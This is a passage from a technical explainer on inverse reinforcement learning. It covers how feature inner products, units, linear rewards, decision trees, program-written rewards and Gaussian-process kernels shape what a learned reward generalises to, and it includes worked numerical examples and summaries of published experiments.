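For route C, the linear inner products are 0.9 with A, 0.1 with B and 0.82 with itself. The first update therefore changes C's reward by 0.417 × 0.9 − 0.083 × 0.1 − 0.333 × 0.82 = +0.09, as before. The driver's preference for A raised C's reward by more than the avoidance of C lowered it.

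These numbers also show that f · f′ is not a distance. An error at C changes A's reward by 0.9 units and C's own by only 0.82, so C has a stronger effect on A than on itself. A state with features (2, 0) lies seven times as far from A as C does, yet its inner product with A is 2. Long feature vectors have strong effects wherever they are. The distance has to subtract this out:

‖f − f′‖² = f · f + f′ · f′ − 2 f · f′.

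Only when all feature vectors have the same length does a larger inner product always mean a smaller distance.

A large inner product also doesn't mean that two states have similar rewards. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains that, for value functions, the inner product describes how much an update at one state affects the other, not how similar their values were at the start. A neural network starts with random weights, so two states with a large inner product can begin with different predicted rewards, which then rise and fall together without the gap closing.

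Strong connections can also do harm. Achiam and colleagues study Q-learning, in which the learner's targets depend on its own estimates, so an error that spreads to other states can feed back on itself. When γ = 0.99, their stability guarantee for linear functions requires each state–action pair's connections to all other pairs, weighted by how often they appear in the data, to total less than about 0.5% of its connection to itself. They consider this condition extremely restrictive, and linear methods often work without meeting it. Reward learning from fixed demonstrations does not have quite the same feedback, so the result is more a reason for caution about strong generalisation than a prediction about learned rewards.

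*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named the inner product of a network's gradients the neural tangent kernel. It proved that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, although the kernel changes in networks of ordinary size.

Even a network with one hidden unit, g(x) = a max(0, b · x), shows this. When the unit is active at both states, the kernel is (b · x)(b · x′) + a² x · x′. With a = 1 and b = (1, 1), the kernel is 1.9 between A and C and 1 between A and B. If training moves b to (2, 0.5), these values become 4.6 and 1. The features of the three routes have not changed, but what the network learns about A now carries over to C far more strongly than to B.

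In experiments on larger networks, such changes tend to suit the task. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the kernel becomes better aligned with the training targets during training. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a network with one hidden layer learned addition modulo 97 from half of all possible sums. The periodic structure of the task grew stronger in the kernel between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although accuracy on the training sums had stopped improving for much of that time. A good fit to the training data therefore doesn't determine how a network will treat new inputs. Theorists sometimes avoid changes in the kernel by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights, as *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) does for a neural reward.

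The same inner product appears in reward models for language models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two ways to get a reward from one language model. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the hidden representation, the list of numbers that the language model computes for a prompt and response. If that representation stays fixed, training on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the reward of any other response in proportion to

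h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the three representations. An implicit reward model instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to the response, relative to its probability before training. Its update also depends on which exact words the responses share.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In the implicit models, raising the reward of one wording had lowered the reward of other wordings with the same meaning. The data and the starting models were the same, so the difference must come from how each kind computes reward. However, on subjects that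 differed from the training data, such as mathematics or code after training on general chat, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones or better.

### Changing the units of a feature

Distances and inner products depend on the units of the features. Suppose someone records the back-road share as a percentage and leaves the motorway share as a fraction. The features of B become (0, 100) and those of C become (0.9, 10). A linear reward without a penalty fits exactly as before, since a back-road weight one hundredth as large gives the same rewards.

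The value of a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1 between A and C falls from 0.99 to practically zero. The kernel now treats the three routes as unrelated, much like a table. The order of the neighbours can also change. A fourth route D, half motorway and half ordinary road, has features (0.5, 0). With fractions, A is at a distance of 0.14 from C and 0.5 from D, but with the percentage A is closer to D because C is now 10 units away.

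A penalty on the weights makes a linear model depend on units as well. If the learner maximises the average log-likelihood minus ½‖θ‖² and both features are fractions, A ends up 1.18 times as likely as B. If the back-road feature is a percentage instead, A is 1.92 times as likely, the same as with no penalty, because the back-road weight can now be so small that the penalty hardly affects it.

The standard remedy is to normalise the features, for example by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but this only replaces one choice of units with another. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows that the method of normalising can change the fitted model dramatically. For features that are either 0 or 1, such as a toll-road indicator, the proportion of ones directly affects the size of the fitted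 weight. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this effect when the penalty is on squared weights, and dividing by the variance reduces it when the penalty is on absolute weights, but both corrections make the estimates noisier. Whoever chooses the units therefore also decides, often unintentionally, which states count as similar.

### Does imposed smoothness improve prediction?

A Lipschitz bound on its own gives weak generalisation when there are many features. Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, and the reward changes by no more than the largest change in any one feature. To estimate the reward to within 0.05 everywhere, a learner can divide each feature into ten intervals and find the reward at the centre of every cell. That takes 100 cells with two features and ten billion with ten features.

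Long and colleagues prove a bound on the average loss per episode for a learner that knows a smooth reward but has to learn smooth transitions. This bound similarly shrinks more slowly with more variables. With one state variable and one action variable, it halves when the number of episodes grows 16-fold. With four state variables and two action variables, the number of episodes has to grow about 2,000-fold. Assuming a linear reward avoids this growth because linearity is a much stronger assumption than smoothness.

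Smoothness can still help when it applies to one well-understood variable. Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, predicted how risky it is for an off-road vehicle to drive over a patch of ground. The risk depends on the shape of the ground and on the angle of approach φ, since a rock can be smooth on one side and sharp on the other. Their network takes in only the shape. It outputs the coefficients of a formula for the risk at any angle:

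risk score(φ) = σ(a₀/2 + Σₖ [aₖ cos kφ + bₖ sin kφ]), for k from 1 to n,

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The network produces eight such scores, one for each level of tyre deformation, and normalises them into probabilities. Each score is smooth in φ, with a Lipschitz constant of at most ¼ Σₖ k √(aₖ² + bₖ²). A wave with k = 5 therefore adds five times as much to the bound as one of the same height with k = 1.

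The researchers collected 24,000 drives over random obstacles in a simulator, and rotated copies brought the total to 216,000. For comparison, they trained a network of about the same size that received the angle as an ordinary input. That network soon overfitted, and its lowest loss on test data was 0.15, while the smooth version reached 0.09.

A simulated vehicle then crossed a field of 1,500 obstacles from 100 starting points. It arrived undamaged in 91% of runs with the smooth model, 85% with the angle as an input, and 73% with a model that ignored the angle. The gap between 91% and 85% is six runs, which could be chance, so the lower test loss is better evidence that smoothness helps. The larger gap to 73% shows mainly that the angle matters.

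The formula also treats 0° and 360° as the same direction. The comparison network did not, and its predictions jumped at that point, so some of the improvement may come from periodicity instead of smoothness. The network also learned from measured tyre deformation, whereas a reward learner has no measured rewards.

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of waves n in a simpler test with a single row of obstacles. The vehicle succeeded 91 times with n = 1, 95 times with n = 3 and 94 times with n = 5, compared with 92 for the network with the angle as an input. They suspect that n = 1 is too smooth to match how the risk changes with the angle. The differences are small, and the test losses for the three settings were similar, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how much smoothness is best.

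## What can a linear reward express, and what do logical rules add?

The simplest way to share rewards between states is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ · f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … + θₖfₖ(s).

A linear reward is linear in the features, but it need not be linear in the state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used a linear reward for the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their features were Gaussian functions of the car's position, each close to 1 near its own centre and close to 0 far away. A weighted sum of these functions can approximate almost any smooth curve. If position were the only feature, the reward could only rise or fall steadily along the track, so it could not peak in the middle.

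Linear rewards are also easy to fit. Under the maximum entropy model, when each action has only one possible outcome, the loss for a demonstrated path ζ is log Z(θ) − θ · f(ζ). The second term is linear in θ. The first term's curvature in any direction is the variance of the paths' feature totals in that direction. Variance is never negative, so the loss is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If every possible path has the same total for some feature, the variance is zero and the loss is flat in that direction, so no demonstration can determine the feature's weight.

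### What matching the expert's features guarantees

When the reward is linear, the value of a policy depends only on how much of each feature it collects. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these discounted totals the feature expectations of the policy:

μ(π) = E[ f(s₀) + γ f(s₁) + γ² f(s₂) + … ].

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the value of π is θ · μ(π). Now suppose a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights with ‖θ‖ ≤ 1,

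|θ · μ_E − θ · μ(π)| = |θ · (μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε.

The Lipschitz bound for linear rewards relies on the first inequality. The learner does not need to know the expert's weights, because the bound holds for all possible weights.

One of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and call its feature expectations μ̄.
2. Set θ = μ_E − μ̄, which rewards the features that the expert collects more of.
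3. Compute the optimal policy for this reward, and its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from μ̄ to the new feature expectations and move μ̄ to the point on it closest to μ_E. Go back to step 2 unless the remaining distance is at most ε.

The result is a mixture of the policies found along the way. The agent picks one at random at the start and follows it throughout.

This guarantee covers behaviour, not the reward. The weights in step 2 are the remaining gap between expert and learner, so they shrink towards zero as the algorithm succeeds, and the final weights don't estimate what the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may never recover the true reward. The guarantee is enough for imitating the expert in the same environment, but it gives no reason to trust the weights in a different one.

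For k features, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the learner has at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of states does not appear. With ten features, γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and a permitted loss of 1 out of a maximum value of 10, the formula asks for about 12,000 demonstrations. It covers the worst case, so fewer will often do.

Abbeel and Ng also allow for a true reward that is only roughly linear. If the best weighted sum is wrong by at most E in any state, each policy's value is wrong by at most E + γE + γ²E + … = E/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies can double this error, so the learner may lose up to 2E/(1 − γ) on top of ε. They call this a graceful degradation, but the loss can be large if E is large.

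### A rule that no weights can express

Levine and colleagues designed Objectworld to be hard for linear rewards. Each object has an inner and an outer colour, and the true reward depends on only two of the outer colours. They specify the signs of the rewards, and with sizes of 1 the rule is:

- +1 within 3 cells of colour 1 and within 2 cells of colour 2;
- −1 within 3 cells of colour 1 but not within 2 cells of colour 2;
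- 0 everywhere else.

The learner receives the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. In another version, it receives yes/no features for whether each distance is below 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the width of the grid. With two colours on a 32-by-32 grid, there are 128 of these features, and the rule needs only two of them, labelled here as a (near colour 1) and b (near colour 2).

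A linear function could not reproduce the true rewards even if the learner knew them and the other 126 features were removed. The table shows the least-squares fit with all four combinations weighted equally.

| a | b | True reward | Best linear fit | −a + 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average true reward is 0 with colour 1 nearby and 0 without it, so a gets a weight of 0. The average is 0.5 with colour 2 nearby and −0.5 without it, so b gets a weight of 1. The fit also includes a constant of −0.5, which does not affect the optimal policy. In the fitted reward, colour 2 raises the reward everywhere and colour 1 has no effect. An agent with this reward will settle beside a colour 2 object where the true reward is 0, and will cross cells where the true reward is −1 to get there.

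No other way of fitting the weights would solve the problem. The weight on a must be positive for the cell near both colours to rank above the cell near colour 2 only, but negative for the cell near colour 1 only to rank below the empty cell.

The feature-matching guarantee fails here too. Suppose the expert spends half its discounted time near both colours and half near neither, earning an average of 0.5 per step. A learner that spends half its discounted time near colour 1 only and half near colour 2 only has the same feature expectations but earns an average of −0.5 per step. With γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is 10 lower than the expert's, the largest gap that the bound 2E/(1 − γ) allows when E = 0.5.

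The reward can be fitted exactly by adding one feature, the conjunction ab, which is 1 when both colours are near and 0 otherwise. Then r = −a + 2ab matches the true reward in all four cases, and it is still linear in a and ab. A linear reward can represent any function of n yes/no features if it has a weight for each of the 2ⁿ possible conjunctions. It is then as large as a table with one entry per combination of feature values, so the difficulty is finding the few conjunctions that matter.

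### Searching for conjunctions

A conjunction can include each feature, include its negation or leave it out, so 128 features allow 3¹²⁸ conjunctions, or about 10⁶¹. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduces FIRL, an algorithm that searches this space. It alternates between finding rewards that explain the demonstrations and fitting a regression tree to those rewards. Each leaf of the tree is a conjunction, such as "near colour 1 and not near colour 2", and serves as a feature in the next round.

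A test of FIRL used a simulated three-lane highway with many irrelevant features. The "lawful" expert drives fast but does not speed in the right lane.

| Method | Actions unlike the expert's | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosted maximum margin planning | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 |

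Both linear methods drove at close to the lowest speed, and Abbeel and Ng's did barely better than random. The videos show the policies on a stretch of highway not used in training, where the feature-matching guarantee does not apply. The boosted method builds extra features with small decision trees, and in this version it started with a speed feature the researchers knew was relevant. It matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane, so a matching average is weak evidence that a method has learned the rule.

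In FIRL, each state falls into one leaf, so only one conjunction applies to it. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let several conjunctions apply to one state and add up their weights. Their method starts from a prior that favours few conjunctions built from few features. It then repeatedly proposes small changes, such as adding a feature to a conjunction or negating one, and tends to keep those that make the demonstrations more probable.

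On an Objectworld with rewards of 1, −2 and 0, FIRL produced 21 features and Choi and Kim's method produced four:

| Weight | Condition |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | at least 9 cells from colour 3 |

The first two conditions match the true rule, up to the scale of the rewards. The other two are mistakes that anyone who knows colour 3 is irrelevant can spot. For a cell near colour 1 only, they set the reward at −11.02 if colour 3 is far away and −18.82 if it is close, but the true reward is the same in both cases.

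The method was accurate as well as readable. It had a lower expected value difference than FIRL and did about as well as the Gaussian process of Levine and colleagues. It did better than both when the demonstrator took random actions 20% of the time. On the highway, the Gaussian process did slightly better.

### Rewards as decision trees

A decision tree can also serve as the reward function. For Objectworld, the tree first splits on whether colour 1 is near. If it isn't, the reward is 0. If it is, the reward is +1 when colour 2 is also near and −1 otherwise.

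Each question in a reward tree generally compares one feature with a threshold, so the leaves divide the feature space into boxes. All states in a box have the same reward, and the reward jumps at the thresholds, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A tree therefore suits a true reward with sharp limits better than one that changes gradually, which it has to approximate in steps. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) presents such trees as a compromise between linear rewards, which can express little, and neural networks, which people cannot read.

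A tiny change in a threshold usually changes no predictions at all, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, proposed learning the tree from pairwise preferences instead. The later version of the method has four stages:

1. Use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate a total reward for each recorded trajectory.
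2. Divide each total evenly over the trajectory's time steps. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the time steps that fall into it.
3. Add the question that leaves the fewest preferences wrongly predicted, and repeat.
4. Remove questions that contribute too little.

For example, if a leaf contains four steps from a trajectory worth 0.5 per step and one from a trajectory worth −1 per step, its reward is (4 × 0.5 − 1)/5 = 0.2.

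Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, tested the trees on three tasks for a simulated fast jet, with 30 features and 1,000 preferences. A known reward function, rather than human pilots, generated the preferences. The researchers measured how much performance an agent loses by training on the learned reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of what a random policy would lose.

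| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a straight path | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase another jet | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

A negative number means the agent did better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way. The tree did worst on the first task, the only one whose true reward is linear. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees catch up with networks as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this. They did not try a linear reward, the obvious choice for the first task.

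The tree's advantage is that people can check it. In the chase task, the true reward heavily penalizes altitudes below 50 and is highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet. The best tree, which had 17 leaves, found the altitude limit, but its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it could not distinguish a distance of 20 from one of 40. One leaf took its reward from a single time step. The researchers could trace each such number back to the preferences behind it.

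Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, made trees trainable by gradient descent. At each question, a state goes left with probability σ(β(w · x + b)), where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, w and b are learned, and β sets the decision's sharpness. The "soft" reward averages the leaves' values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The "hard" reward uses only the most probable leaf, so a reader can trace a prediction through a few decisions.

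On grids where each cell showed a handwritten digit worth its own value, the soft reward led to 97.3% of the best possible return and the hard one to 92.9%, compared with 97.7% for a neural network. The tree for this task already had 16 leaves, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret. On the Atari game Breakout, the typical score was at most 29 with any version of the tree and 49 with a network. Using the readable version therefore lowers performance, and the loss seems to grow with the difficulty of the task.

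In their most useful result, inspecting the learned tree revealed an error that performance alone did not. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the true reward requires the pole to stay within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far. The learned tree checked almost only the angle, which Kalra and Brown could see before training any agent on it. Agents trained on the tree's hard reward scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position but only about 8 when the cart started at the edge, while agents trained on the true reward scored 172 from there. A neural network trained on the same preferences had the same fault, and its agents scored 21 from the edge, but Kalra and Brown could discover this only by training an agent and testing it.

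### Rewards as programs

Conjunctions and axis-aligned trees can only combine the features they receive. A program can also compute new ones. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python function of the state:

1. The language model looks at states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and writes several candidate functions.
2. A score rates each function by how well its rewards separate the expert's states from the others.
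3. The language model receives the code of a high-scoring function, together with states that the function handled badly, and rewrites it. The best functions survive to the next round.

If necessary, an agent trains on the best function, and its behaviour provides new negative examples.

Sapora and colleagues tested this on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with tasks such as going to a red ball. The state is an array of integers for each object's type, colour and status, so the program has to compute the agent's location from the array. With eight expert demonstrations per task, agents trained on a single program for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, which trains a network to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's, reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task. However, GAIL's network received images rather than the array,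 which may explain some of the difference.

The programs separated expert states from the others without error on every BabyAI task, but this did not always make them good rewards. On a new task that the researchers invented in case the language model had seen the public ones, agents trained on the program still succeeded only 35% of the time, against 79% with the true reward. One possible reason is that the program detected success but rewarded progress towards it too little. Sapora and colleagues saw agents get stuck for this reason on another task, and asking the language model to add intermediate rewards helped.

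If a program contains only yes/no tests, its rewards are constant within regions and jump between them, as in a tree. If it also returns a distance or a speed, the rewards can change gradually. Long lists of numbers are harder to handle. For a simulated humanoid, the programs led to returns of about 5,800 to 5,900, while GAIL with 200 demonstrations reached 6,521. The researchers suspect that the language models they used, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, could not make sense of so many numbers as text. Newer models have surpassed both and may handle longer lists.

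Rewards written as code can also be hard to understand. *Eureka* (2023) had a language model write rewards from task descriptions, and *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes the results as effective but lacking in interpretability and compositional structure. In the BabyAI experiments, the language model began to reuse its own functions, such as one that finds the agent's position, and wrote few new ones after the tenth round. *MLREF* (2026) bases its reward design method on such reuse.

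### When a weighted sum is enough

Levine and colleagues concede that they chose their 2011 experiments to be difficult for linear rewards. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, they expect the linear maximum entropy method to do about as well as their Gaussian process, but they say this condition is often hard to ensure in practice.

Real driving seems to come fairly close to that case. Choi and Kim predicted 500 taxi trips in San Francisco from features such as road type, speed limit and turn angle. The figures show how much of the distance each method predicted correctly:

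- shortest path: 32.9%;
- linear maximum entropy method: 42.8%;
- linear Bayesian method: 46.9%;
- Bayesian method with conjunctions: 48.7%.

The last two methods use the same model of the driver, so comparing them isolates the effect of the conjunctions, which is less than two percentage points and not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures. Six of the nine learned features were single conditions rather than conjunctions, such as a hard left turn (−2.40) or a speed limit above 40 mph (−1.38). The weights also made highways less attractive than main streets. Choi and Kim attribute this to the trips being short, 2.3 miles on average. A reward learned from these trips might therefore be wrong for long ones, whether or not it uses conjunctions.

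Researchers still use linear rewards when they want to read the weights directly. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) describe computer intruders with six features, including evasion, impact and sophistication, and rank each attacker's preferences by the weights. Their features already contain logical rules. "Sophistication", for example, is 1 only when an attacker who is not yet inside a system gains full privileges in a single step, a conjunction the researchers wrote by hand. Nobody knows the attackers' true rewards, so Shinde and Doshi checked whether two learning methods agreed on the weights. This check cannot detect a missing feature if both methods use the same six.

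## What does a Gaussian process assume about the reward?

A Gaussian process assumes only how strongly the rewards at any two feature vectors x and x′ covary, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives this covariance. It doesn't fix the shape of g in advance, as a linear reward does, or the kind of pieces g can have, as a tree does.

### A probability distribution over reward functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) formally defines it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the rewards, one for each feature vector. Before the learner has any data, each reward usually has mean 0, and the rewards at feature vectors x and x′ have covariance k(x, x′). The function k is the kernel, which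 Rasmussen and Williams write "defines nearness or similarity".

With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, the rewards of two states have a correlation of 0.995 if their features are 0.1 apart, 0.61 if they are 1 apart and 0.01 if they are 3 apart. A reward function that jumps between close neighbours is therefore very improbable, though possible, while distant states can have almost any combination of rewards. The kernel expresses this smoothness assumption as a formula that others can inspect and change. According to *The Kernel Cookbook*, the choice of kernel determines almost everything about how a Gaussian process generalises.

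Suppose each state has a single feature x, and the learner somehow knows that the reward is +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 3. Collect the known rewards in a list u. The prediction at any other x is again Gaussian, with

mean = K(x,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ u

variance = k(x, x) − K(x,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ K(u,x),

where K(u,u) is the table of kernel values between the known points, and K(x,u) is the row of kernel values between x and those points. The kernel value between 0 and 3 is exp(−4.5) = 0.011, so K(u,u)⁻¹u is about (1.011, −1.011). At x = 1, the kernel values are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−2) = 0.135, and the mean is 1.011 × 0.607 − 1.011 × 0.135 = 0.48. The table compares the process with a straight line through the same two points.

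| x | Process: mean | Process: standard deviation | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.61 | 0.80 | −1.67 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −5.67 |

Far from both points, the process's prediction returns to 0, with the same uncertainty as before any data, while the line keeps falling. Which is better depends on the feature. If x is the distance to an object that matters only nearby, as in Objectworld, returning to 0 is right. If x is the expected delay on a road, the line is probably the better guess, because the process would predict a neutral reward of 0 for a ten-hour delay far longer than any in the data.

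*Regression* shows that a linear reward with Gaussian uncertainty about its weights is itself a Gaussian process. If the weights are independent and equally uncertain, the covariance between the rewards of states s and s′ is proportional to f(s) · f(s′). The Gaussian kernel also gives nearly linear predictions when its length scale is long. In the example, the prediction at x = 6 is −2.74 with a length scale of 10, instead of −0.01.

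The Gaussian kernel also assumes more smoothness than many problems have, since it gives functions with derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams report that Stein considered this unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn kernels, whose smoothness is adjustable. The roughest commonly used Matérn kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), gives functions that are continuous but have no slope anywhere. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between values at points 0.1 apart is 0.905 under this kernel, compared with 0.995 under the Gaussian kernel.

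### Learning the rewards and the kernel together

In inverse reinforcement learning, nobody knows the reward at any point. The algorithm of Levine and colleagues, called GPIRL, therefore treats the rewards u as unknowns. They belong to a limited set of feature vectors called inducing points, and the Gaussian process fills in the reward everywhere else. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the feature vectors of all states on the demonstrated paths as inducing points, and add random states until the set has the desired size.
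2. Start with some rewards u at these points and some kernel parameters θ.
3. Calculate the reward of every state, r = K(r,u) K(u,u)⁻¹ u.
4. Run soft value iteration on r, and compute the log-probability of the expert's actions.
5. Add the log-probability of u and θ under the Gaussian process.
6. Change u and θ in a direction that raises the sum, and return to step 3.

The objective is therefore

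log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ),

where D stands for the demonstrations. The first term measures how well the reward explains the behaviour, and the second how plausible that reward is for a smooth function. With m inducing points, the second term is

log P(u, θ) = −½ uᵀK(u,u)⁻¹u − ½ log |K(u,u)| − (m/2) log 2π + log P(θ).

The term uᵀK(u,u)⁻¹u penalises different rewards at points that the kernel correlates strongly. The determinant |K(u,u)| is small when the kernel strongly correlates many points, so the determinant term favours simple kernels.

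The two known points show how these parts affect the choice of length scale. With rewards of +1 and −1, a length scale of 1 gives u a probability density about 800 million times as high as a length scale of 10 does, because functions with a length scale of 10 change so slowly that they hardly ever take opposite values 3 units apart. If both rewards were +1, the length scale of 10 would give the higher density, by a factor of 5.5. *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2016) shows in a regression example that a very short length scale can fit the data almost exactly without giving the data the highest log-probability.

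GPIRL learns a separate relevance weight λₖ for each feature:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)²).

Here β is the overall variance of the reward. In *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, Williams writes each weight as one over a squared length scale, so a weight of 0 corresponds to an infinite length scale. Suppose two Objectworld cells are equally far from colours 1 and 2, but one is 4 cells further from an irrelevant colour 3. With λ = 1 for every feature and β = 1, their kernel value is exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003, so the learner treats them as unrelated. If λ₃ is 0 instead, the kernel value is 1 and the cells must have the same reward.

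The technique is called automatic relevance determination, a name that *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive* (2017) traces to work on neural networks in the 1990s. It also makes the choice of units matter less. If someone records a feature as a percentage instead of a fraction, a weight 10,000 times smaller gives the same kernel, although a penalty on the weights can still favour one unit over the other.

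A small weight doesn't prove that the expert ignores a feature. Piironen and Vehtari, in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, warn that a long length scale may mean only that the feature has a linear effect. In the example above, the process with length scale 10 is almost a straight line, yet its reward falls steeply with x. Readers therefore can't interpret relevance weights as they would the weights of a linear reward.

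### Preventing a trivial solution

Because GPIRL learns u, it could reach a solution that ordinary regression rules out. If every λₖ is 0, the kernel can't distinguish the inducing points, so the determinant of K(u,u) is 0 and −½ log |K(u,u)| is infinite. In regression, the observed outputs differ, so a kernel that forces them to be equal fits infinitely badly. GPIRL can avoid that penalty by shrinking all the rewards in u to 0 at the same time. The result would have an unbounded score and contain no information about what the expert wants.

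Levine and colleagues first assume that the positions of the inducing points are slightly uncertain, with variance σ² = 0.005 in each feature. This assumption multiplies the kernel value between different points by exp(−σ² Σₖ λₖ). With one feature and λ = 1, two inducing points in the same place have a correlation of 0.995 instead of 1, so neither is completely redundant.

That protection disappears as the weights approach 0, so log P(θ) also includes a penalty of half the sum of the squared entries of K(u,u)⁻¹. For two points with β = 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the determinant term adds about 2 to the objective, while the penalty subtracts about 5,000. The gap grows as the correlation approaches 1.

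A further penalty, Σₖ log(λₖ + 1), encourages the learner to use few features. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. Strengthening a feature already in use therefore adds less to the penalty than bringing in a new one.

The objective remains non-convex when the kernel is learned, so the optimiser can stop at a local optimum. Levine and colleagues restart it a few times from random positions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) instead writes the problem for finite state spaces as a convex quadratic program, which has no poor local optima. For larger spaces, it combines a Gaussian process with graphs of the preferences that the expert's decisions reveal. This method was more accurate than an established algorithm, but only on small problems.

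### A reward with a sharp edge

In Objectworld, the reward changes abruptly about 3 cells from colour 1 and is flat elsewhere. A Gaussian process with one length scale per feature cannot describe both parts. A short length scale can capture the abrupt change, but it treats the rewards at distances of 6 and 12 cells as unrelated, even though they are the same. A long length scale relates those rewards but smooths out the abrupt change.

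Levine and colleagues address this with a warped kernel, which passes each feature through an S-shaped function before comparing states:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/c)).

The learner fits the centre m and width c along with the other parameters. With m = 3 and c = 0.25, distances of 2.5 and 3.5 become 0.12 and 0.88, while 6 and 12 both become almost 1. If β = 1 and the relevance weight is 10, the kernel value is 0.06 between the cells at 2.5 and 3.5, on either side of the edge, and 1 between the cells at 6 and 12. The original kernel with length scale 1 gives 0.61 and almost 0 for the same pairs, the reverse of the pattern needed to match the true reward.

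This is more flexible than fitting an S-shaped reward, because the reward can still rise and fall within the stretched region around m. But it makes local optima more of a problem, because when c is very small, a slight shift of m changes almost nothing at any inducing point, and the gradient no longer shows which way to move the edge.

### The cost of the kernel matrix

Every update inverts K(u,u), which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. If all 1,024 cells of a 32-by-32 grid are inducing points, the inversion takes about a billion operations. With 128 points, it takes 512 times fewer. The time needed to fill in the other states grows only in proportion to their number, although soft value iteration still has to run on all of them.

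In principle, the number of inducing points needs to match the complexity of the reward, not the size of the state space. Two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions. But the locations of those regions aren't known in advance, so the learner needs enough points to cover the range of feature values.

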